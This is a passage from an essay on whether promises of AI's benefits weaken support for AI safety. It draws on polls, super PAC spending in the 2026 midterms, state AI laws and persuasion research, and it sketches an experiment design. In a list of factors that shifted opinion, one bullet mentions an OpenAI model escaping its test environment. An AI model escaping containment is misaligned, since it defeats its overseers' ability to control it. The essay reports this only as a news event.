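Amodei was writing mainly about politicians, who could have divided while voters still agreed. But the best evidence on officials from the time of the early warnings suggests that the parties moved closer together on regulation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans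 and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which narrowed the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. The second survey took place just as warnings about extinction were becoming prominent, so a backlash could still have followed.

### More hope in other countries

Gallup found that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it polled in 2026. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) adds that in 25 of these countries, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. In 18, most expected it to be good for their country.

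These results show that American opinion doesn't represent public opinion everywhere. But they don't show that messages about AI's benefits succeeded abroad after failing in America. American companies make most of the famous promises about AI, and Americans presumably hear them at least as often as anyone else. If hearing them were enough to make people hopeful, Americans should be among the most hopeful people in the world.

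Conditions in each country are a more likely explanation. A family that lives hours from the nearest doctor has more to gain from a medical chatbot than one with good health insurance, and an office worker whose job a chatbot could do has more to lose than other workers. Gallup's percentages also aren't directly comparable with Pew's, because Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement and Gallup asks different questions.

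The Gallup results that Chalfant reports cover only feelings and expectations. They don't show whether people in the more hopeful countries want weaker rules, which would help inform the dispute about safety.

### The campaigns for AI

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife are also among its largest donors. By spring 2026 the group and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

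The group's stated message is mostly about jobs and national strength. In its launch statement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group said its mission was to keep the United States the global leader in AI. Axios reported that when its heads announced Build American AI, they promised to promote AI's opportunities for workers and communities and to challenge "misinformation" from groups they called ideological. Neither statement resembles Amodei's description of life after powerful AI.

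According to Axios, Leading the Future believes that wider use of AI, including more app downloads, helps counter the "AI-doomer" sentiment in public surveys. Critics of positive visions also expect familiarity and good news to make people less worried, but unlike the group, they think this would be bad.

Several other campaigns had similar aims. Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff in Trump's White House, began a $100 million ad campaign to promote the administration's AI agenda during the midterms, according to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*. The agenda included stifling state AI safety laws and building data centers faster. TechNet had complained earlier that people talked too much about "hypotheticals of what could go wrong" with AI. TechNet reports that it first advertised in the Washington, D.C. area, where officials and their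 staff would see the ads, and brought more than 250 people to a Capitol Hill event on AI's benefits.

Supporters of stronger rules also had money. Public First Action had more than $50 million in spring 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic did not allow its donations to be spent on elections. But Amodei personally gave $1 million to the allied super PACs. So American voters heard paid arguments from both sides, which makes it harder to measure the effect of either.

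### The 2026 midterm elections

AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races, by one tracker's count. Leading the Future did well in the spring, especially in Republican primaries. Its candidates won all three Republican races it entered in Texas and North Carolina in March, and it spent $1.1 million on two winning candidates in Georgia.

The super PAC Leading the Future had its largest fight in a Democratic primary in New York City, where it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's money may have helped to defeat Bores without defeating his position. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Bores told The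 Intercept the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". As the losing candidate, he has reasons to see it that way, but spending more than $20 million on one primary did make AI harder to ignore.

In the general election, Leading the Future's biggest bet on a competitive race was the $4.8 million that two of its super PACs spent supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." On the same night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centers helped shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress.

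These results are poor evidence of voters' views on alignment. Most people who oppose data centers have other reasons, and most Republicans supported by AI money from either side lost in a good year for Democrats. Spending on a candidate also isn't the same as praising AI, so the defeats don't tell us much about whether voters believed any particular promise.

Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The donors' later choices suggest they had noticed too. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and campaign finance experts told him the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, where it had little chance of changing who won but could still earn the gratitude of people who would soon be writing laws.

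### From AI safety to AI opportunity

Governments changed their emphasis much more abruptly than the public did. In November 2023 the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The next major summits left "safety" out of their titles. France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later.

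JD Vance, the American vice president, told the Paris summit that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety, but about "AI opportunity". He added that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Three weeks before the summit, President Trump had revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on safe AI.

A summit's title is weak evidence of how much safety work governments support. At Bletchley, governments asked scientists to assess the risks of advanced AI, and the scientists published the *International AI Safety Report* before the Paris summit and a second edition before the New Delhi summit. Vance's speech is better evidence because it described the policy of the country where most leading AI companies are based.

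Vance's speech fits Amodei's judgement in January 2026 that the opportunities AI offers were driving many political decisions. Amodei often talks to policymakers, so his impression is some evidence, but he also lobbies them and was arguing for new rules.

Officials usually describe AI's opportunity in terms of power and growth. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* acknowledges that AI will bring challenges, then argues that conflicting state laws would deprive America of investment and jobs and could give China dominance. In 2026, Trump likewise opposed a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage. These reasons to hurry don't depend on people having heard about benefits such as a possible cure for cancer.

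This makes it less likely that visions such as *Machines of Loving Grace* caused the change. Critics could reply that promising cures makes the race easier to defend in public, and the White House did describe human flourishing as the reward for winning. But voters do not seem to have accepted this argument. Slightly fewer than half of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to compete with China, while about 80% thought the same of human control.

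### State laws and calls to slow down

American states moved in the opposite direction from the White House. California passed a law in 2025 that requires developers of the most advanced AI systems to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require large developers to publish similar plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

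In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Arguments about jobs and China, which the committee's paper had made, weren't enough to save the moratorium. Many senators wanted to protect children, artists or their own states' powers, so the vote doesn't show that 99 senators were worried about losing control of AI.

The laws are still much weaker than the ones people say they want. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. The laws in California and New York mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. A company could obey both with a poor safety plan, as long as it published the plan and followed it. Illinois's audits go further, but how strict they are depends on the standard the auditor uses.

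In autumn 2026, Altman, Amodei and other company leaders called for a slowdown to let regulation catch up. Such a call requires little of them until someone acts on it, so a law with fines is a stronger sign that safety is a priority. Altman and Amodei had also warned about AI's dangers for years, so the call doesn't show that writing positive visions had made them careful.

One reason for the gap between public concern and federal policy is that neither party clearly gains from the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more to handle AI and 21% trusted Republicans more, while 39% said neither party could do a good job. 31% approved of how Trump was handling it. A voter who wants stricter rules but trusts neither party has no obvious way to vote for those rules, especially if she cares more about prices or health care.

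### Why these trends can't show cause

At least six other things changed while companies were promoting AI's benefits:

- AI systems became far more capable, which made both the promises and the dangers more believable.
- More people feared for their jobs. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that losing his job was his main concern about AI.
- Companies built data centers near people's homes, and many residents objected.
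- AI agents caused alarming incidents, such as the OpenAI model's escape from its test environment.
- Companies lobbied officials directly, often in private.
- Rivalry with China gave the government a reason to hurry whatever voters thought.

The first four could easily raise public concern enough to hide a calming effect from messages about AI's benefits. Suppose new data centers and incidents alone would have raised the share of concerned Americans from 52% to 58%, but advertising lowered it by six points. Pew would have found 52% before and after, the same result as if neither had any effect.

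The advertising may also have been too small for a national poll to detect. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that Build American AI's advertisements to recruit supporters had between 10 million and 12 million views by early March 2026. Even if 12 million different adults saw them, that would be about 4% of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States. If the advertisements made 5% of those viewers stop worrying, the national figure would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, which is much less than AP-NORC's 2.9-point margin of error. The group paid for other advertising too, but even ten times as many viewers wouldn't have produced a clear change.

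A comparison between states could separate these effects better. Researchers could have surveyed people in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, where Build American AI began its data center campaign, and in similar states before and after the advertisements appeared, asking about AI safety as well as data centers. The group presumably chose those states because it considered the fight there important, so researchers would need to compare changes in opinion, not just final levels. They could avoid this problem if the group let them choose at random which towns saw the advertisements first.

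Even so, the polls are strong evidence against the claim that messages about AI's benefits have calmed the American public. After two years of famous essays and more than a year of heavily funded campaigns, Americans were no less concerned than in 2023, and most wanted stricter rules. A critic can still argue that concern would have grown slightly faster without the promises, but that is far from the complacency some critics feared. Such a small difference would also fit the experiments on AI messages, in which praise for AI had little or no detectable effect on the rules people wanted.

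The polls are also evidence against the view that warnings alienate the public. Most Americans agree that AI could escape human control and want the government to prevent it. They may still dislike the people who warn them, since 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

These trends also do little to support the case for positive visions. Support for safety standards reached 86% in a country where only 9% were more excited than concerned about AI, so the public evidently didn't need much hope to want safety. A national poll can't show whether the few people who work on alignment needed hope.

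### Do the promises work on officials and investors instead?

Federal policy shifted from safety toward opportunity, while Pew's measure of public concern hardly changed. It is therefore unlikely that promises of AI's benefits weakened safety policy by calming voters, or that warnings weakened it by driving voters away. If either had a large effect on policy, it was probably by influencing policymakers.

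Local officials reacted to the arrival of ChatGPT much as the public did. In surveys by Hatz and colleagues, the share who expected AI's overall effect up to the year 2100 to be negative rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023, and support for regulation rose from 56% to 74%. Many officials also expected benefits. 62% expected AI to be good for American innovation over the coming decades, and 72% thought that rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair would be beneficial, so at least some must have believed both.

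Democratic and Republican officials also had similar expectations of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were consistently more willing to regulate it. This suggests that officials' expectations may matter less than their views on what government should do. If so, an essay about AI curing diseases or causing extinction could change what officials expect from AI without changing how they vote.

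These officials are an imperfect guide to Congress. Most thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so lobbyists had little reason to visit them. Hatz and colleagues also finished their second survey two years before Leading the Future existed. But 52% of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Members of Congress who feel the same way may rely heavily on whoever briefs them, and the industry can afford to send more people.

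Some of the AI industry's advertising seems designed to influence officials through the public. Build American AI spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to help "beat China" and keep jobs in America by giving their contact details, according to Transformer. The group then described the more than 500,000 people who signed up as grassroots supporters. The sign-ups cost about a dollar each, much less than it would take to change many people's minds. The cryptocurrency industry had used a similar list to persuade politicians that "crypto voters" existed, and got its supporters to write to Congress.

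This method could work without making anyone less worried about AI, by gathering people who already like AI, or who want to beat China, and making them look numerous. A legislator who sees 500,000 names may not know that most of her constituents want AI to slow down. Some of the signers may also want AI to slow down, and may have signed because one advertisement said that "Congress must act now", which could sound like a call for stricter rules.

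Candidates also had reason to worry about being seen with the industry. Axios reported that advocacy organizations wrote to a group of Democrats in spring 2026, urging them to reject Leading the Future's support. Innovation Council Action, a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, planned to score lawmakers on their support for that agenda and use the scores to decide whom to oppose. A legislator who fears a low score might vote against a safety law regardless of what she thinks of AI's benefits.

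There is less evidence about investors. Andreessen and Horowitz had a great deal to gain from AI and paid for a campaign against strict rules, as the argument about the glittering prize would predict. But Anthropic also had a great deal to gain and paid for a campaign in favor of safeguards, so the prospect of gain evidently doesn't determine which side a donor takes.

Researchers could test how briefings on AI affect real votes in the 2027 state legislative sessions, for which Build American AI planned to expand its campaign, as Axios reported. They could send a briefing on AI's benefits to a random half of the legislators in several states, then compare how the two halves voted on bills about safety testing. A second briefing that added the risks would show whether a conditional vision affects legislators' votes differently.

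## Whether wording and speaker change the effect

Defenders and critics of positive visions may disagree partly because they have different messages in mind. A long essay and a short advertisement can promise the same cure, but only the essay has room to explain what could go wrong. These three invented texts contain the same promise and differ only in how they treat the risk.

| Version | Text |
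|---|---|
| Bare promise | "Within ten years, AI could cure most cancers and prevent Alzheimer's disease. It could run thousands of experiments at once and find treatments that would take people decades." |
| Brief condition | The same text, but starting "If we manage the risks, then within ten years…" |
| Explained condition | The same text, followed by: "But an AI that can run laboratories could also do enormous harm, and nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under control. Researchers need time and money to solve this problem, and outside experts need to test each powerful system before its release. We can get the cures safely only if they do this work." |

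Critics expect the bare promise to make people less worried about AI. They expect adding a brief condition to help little, because readers will remember the promised cure and forget the condition, just as Mowshowitz feared people would mistake Amodei's scenario for a baseline. A reader who sees the condition explained is very unlikely to make that mistake. But she still hears about AI's benefits, so a critic who thinks the appeal of those benefits makes AI hard to restrain should expect this version to do less for safety than a warning alone.

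If Amodei is right that people need hope as well as fear, the explained condition should make readers more careful than a warning alone does. It also gives them a wish and an obstacle, as mental contrasting requires. Those who defend publicizing AI's benefits by pointing to the size of the stakes should expect even the bare promise to make readers a little more careful, because it gives them more to lose. They should expect the brief condition to do this slightly better.

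People who blame warnings would disagree about the explained condition. Huang would presumably worry that it scares people and prefer the bare promise. Amodei objects to sensational warnings, but the explained condition is calm and asks for limited measures, so he should expect it to cause no backlash.

### Mentioning a risk and answering it

A *two-sided message* presents both the case for something and the case against it. Some only mention the opposing case, while others also answer it. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) compared both kinds with one-sided messages, using 17 different messages. Two-sided messages that answered the opposing case were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages, and then by two-sided messages that only mentioned the opposing case. Jackson and Allen had found the same order in a 1987 meta-analysis.

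Answering an objection also makes a message more credible, at least outside advertising. The few studies of advertisements have found no clear gain in credibility or persuasion. This matters here because many people will take a company head's promise as an advertisement.

Whether a message is one-sided or two-sided doesn't reliably predict the result of any one campaign. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalyzed 107 studies comparing the two forms, with 20,111 people. On average there was no difference (a correlation of −0.002), perhaps partly because answering objections helps and merely mentioning them hurts. They estimated that the correlation in a similar new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.277 to 0.273, so either form might be more persuasive.

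They found much the same for 29 other choices, such as whether to tell a story or use humor. Only two of the 30 choices gave an advantage that campaigners could expect in nearly every new study. One was including more evidence, which supports Amodei's advice to stick to facts. The explained condition might therefore work better if it described an outside test that had caught a dangerous system.

In this research, "persuasive" means that people moved toward the message's main claim, which in all three invented texts is that AI could cure disease. If Allen and colleagues' order holds for AI, the brief condition should make people slightly less enthusiastic about AI than the bare promise does, because it raises a doubt without answering it. That would mildly support the hope that a short clause can prevent complacency, provided readers notice the clause.

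Answering the objection could be worse for safety than merely mentioning it. If a company head grants that some people worry about losing control of AI but says her engineers have solved the problem, readers who believe her will think better of AI and see less need for outside testing. The explained condition addresses the same worry by describing work that people still have to do, which gives readers something to demand. Researchers can't distinguish these effects if they measure only agreement with the main claim.

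### Who makes the promise

Many Americans want what AI companies promise but don't trust the companies. In an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, described in Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*, nearly half wanted AI to cure diseases, the most common hope, while 15% trusted AI companies to make key decisions. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, but nearly three-quarters also supported slow, heavily regulated development.

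Few surveys ask whether people believe what a speaker tells them about AI. Edelman (2024), a public relations firm, asked more broadly whom people in 26 countries trusted to tell the truth about new technologies. On average, 74% trusted scientists, 66% trusted a company's technical experts and 51% trusted chief executives. Ries, commenting on the results in Fortune (2024), thought people trusted scientists partly because they seemed independent of money and politics.

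More recent American polls are mostly about responsibility and power. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, while 34% didn't trust the chief executives of AI companies at all. Wilkins's *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (2026) reports that 69% of people aged 18 to 34 didn't trust Altman to act responsibly on AI. But a person who doesn't want Altman to make decisions for her can still believe his forecast about cancer, since he knows things about AI that she doesn't.

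People also trust some other institutions with AI even less than they trust AI companies. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) subtracts the share of people who don't trust an institution to use AI responsibly from the share who do. AI companies scored −14, news organizations −22 and the federal government −28. Having a journalist or an official deliver the message instead of a company head might therefore help little. Brodeur and colleagues also found that it hardly mattered whether a scientist or the news media delivered a message.

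Knowing where a message comes from doesn't always change its effect. The main finding of a 2025 paper is its title, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*.

The study's participants read policy arguments of about 100 words that cited statistics and quoted experts, so they may have judged the evidence and ignored the label. A label that reveals a financial interest could have a different effect, because it gives readers a reason to doubt the speaker's motives.

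*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a test of this kind for chatbots. People talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds. Some read a general warning first, and in one study another group also learned the chatbot's specific motives. The same method would work for a human speaker. Researchers would tell only some readers of a promise that the speaker owns shares in an AI company.

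If people do discount promises from company heads, the critics' fears apply more to speakers the public trusts. A cancer researcher with nothing to sell may be the most honest source for a promise about cancer, and also the most likely to make people relax about safety. The same promise from a company head might even increase support for strict rules among people who suspect a sales pitch.

The speaker may matter less to people who know little about AI. Bryson Gillette tested people's knowledge of what AI can do, and the 15% with the lowest scores trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers for guidance on AI safety.

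### The missing experiment

Researchers could test these predictions by randomly assigning people to read the bare promise, the brief condition, the explained condition, a warning alone or a control text, such as a description of how hospitals keep records. Half the readers of each text would see it attributed to a company head and half to an independent scientist, which makes ten groups. The researchers should add neutral sentences to the shorter texts so that differences in length don't explain the results.

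*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* also used its "Doomsday" articles to check that a single reading session could change people's views at all. If even a warning changes nothing, finding no effect from a promise of benefits is weak evidence that such promises don't matter.

Choosing the scientist is difficult because Americans trust AI scientists less than other scientists, so a medical researcher might be more credible about cures but know less about controlling AI. A company head and a scientist also differ in fame and expertise, not just financial interest. To isolate the effect of financial interest, researchers could add groups who read the same scientist's words with a note that she owns shares in the company.

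Everyone would then answer questions about risk, rules and delay:

- How likely are people to lose control of advanced AI? This question must be separate from any question about benefits.
- Which specific rules do they support? Since most Americans already favor independent safety standards, the list needs stricter rules, such as a ban on releasing a system that fails an outside test. Otherwise there is little room for support to rise.
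- How many years would they wait for cures so that experts could test the AI first? This has to come last, because it tells the control group about the cures.

Every group must get the same answer choices. Roser notes that many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one, which can lower the share who report a positive view.

Participants should also get a chance to act, such as by sending a letter to their representative through a form on the next page. They should choose what the letter asks for, because an exciting promise could lead people to write in favor of faster AI. Measuring only opinions would be a mistake, because messages can change opinions without changing behavior. ScienceUpFirst describes an experiment on 13,000 Americans in which climate messages changed beliefs but not donations. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents AI-written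 letters from the future, some posing as letters from their own child. The letters increased parents' concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations.

The researchers should repeat the questions about a month later. Kumkale et al.'s meta-analysis of speakers' credibility included only studies that measured attitudes at least twice, because the effects of credibility are likely to change over time. A reader may forget who made a promise before she forgets the promise, so a distrusted company head could become more persuasive with time.

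### How many people it would take

Let *d* be the difference between two groups' average answers, in standard deviations, and *n* the number of people in each group. The standard error of *d*, which measures how much it varies by chance, is √(2/*n*). An effect must be about 2.8 standard errors for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Setting *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) gives *n* ≈ 16/*d*².

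| Effect to detect (*d*) | People per group | People in ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 64,000 |

A *d* of 0.1 is a sensible target. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, the typical difference in effect between two ways of writing a message was a correlation of about 0.10, or a *d* of about 0.2. But that was the effect on what the messages argued for. The bare promise doesn't mention losing control of AI, so its effect on that worry is probably smaller.

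With 1,600 people per group, researchers could detect a rise in the share who write letters from 5% to a little over 7%. If 30% of participants don't return after a month, researchers would need to start with about 2,300 per group to have 1,600 left.

Testing whether the *speaker* changes a text's effect takes more people. Researchers would have to measure the effect of the bare promise when it comes from a company head and when it comes from a scientist, then compare the two. Each estimate has its own random error, so the comparison needs about 32/*d*² people per group. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between the effects would take 3,200 per group, or 32,000 in all. With 1,600 per group, the experiment could reliably detect differences of about 0.14 or larger.

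### Which results would count

The critics would be right about the public if readers of the bare promise saw less risk, supported fewer rules and wrote fewer letters asking for safety tests than readers of the control text, and if these differences lasted a month. If the brief condition had the same effect, company heads could no longer defend a promise by pointing to its clause about risks.

The defenders' case requires the explained condition to raise the priority people give safety more than the control text does. Amodei's stronger claim, that people need hope as well as fear, requires it to do so more than the warning alone, preferably in the letters people send as well as the opinions they report. If it did better than the control text but not the warning, conditional visions would be better for safety than saying nothing, but no better than a sober warning.

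If people who read the warning backed fewer safety rules than the control group, that would support the view that warnings reduce the priority given to safety. Finding only that they liked AI less would not be enough. To test Amodei's complaint about sensational language, researchers would need to add a sensational warning from each speaker, which would require another 3,200 people, and check whether it made Democrats and Republicans disagree more.

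Finding no difference would also be informative. With 1,600 people per group, an estimate of zero would have a margin of error of about 0.07 standard deviations, so any real effect of reading the text once would probably be smaller than that. Critics could still argue that hearing a promise many times has a larger effect.

### Why officials and investors need their own study

The argument about the prize is mainly about officials and investors, who may react differently from the public. In surveys, elites such as chief executives and policymakers worry most about misinformation, inaccuracy and cybersecurity, according to Hatz and colleagues. They are also optimistic about efficiency and profits. A promise to cure cancer might add little to what they already expect, while a promise of growth might matter a great deal to them.

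There are also too few officials for the same design. Hatz and colleagues surveyed about 500 people at a time, and splitting a sample of that size into two groups would reveal only effects of about 0.25 standard deviations or more. A study of officials should therefore compare just two texts, such as the bare promise and the explained condition.

The outcomes measured have to differ too. For legislators, researchers can record votes on a testing bill instead of letters to a representative. Investors could divide real money between a fund that buys shares in any AI company and one that requires outside safety tests but is likely to earn less. If an investor moved money into the first fund after reading about cures, but still rated AI as dangerous as before, that would fit the prediction of the argument about the prize. A survey about risk would not detect this change.
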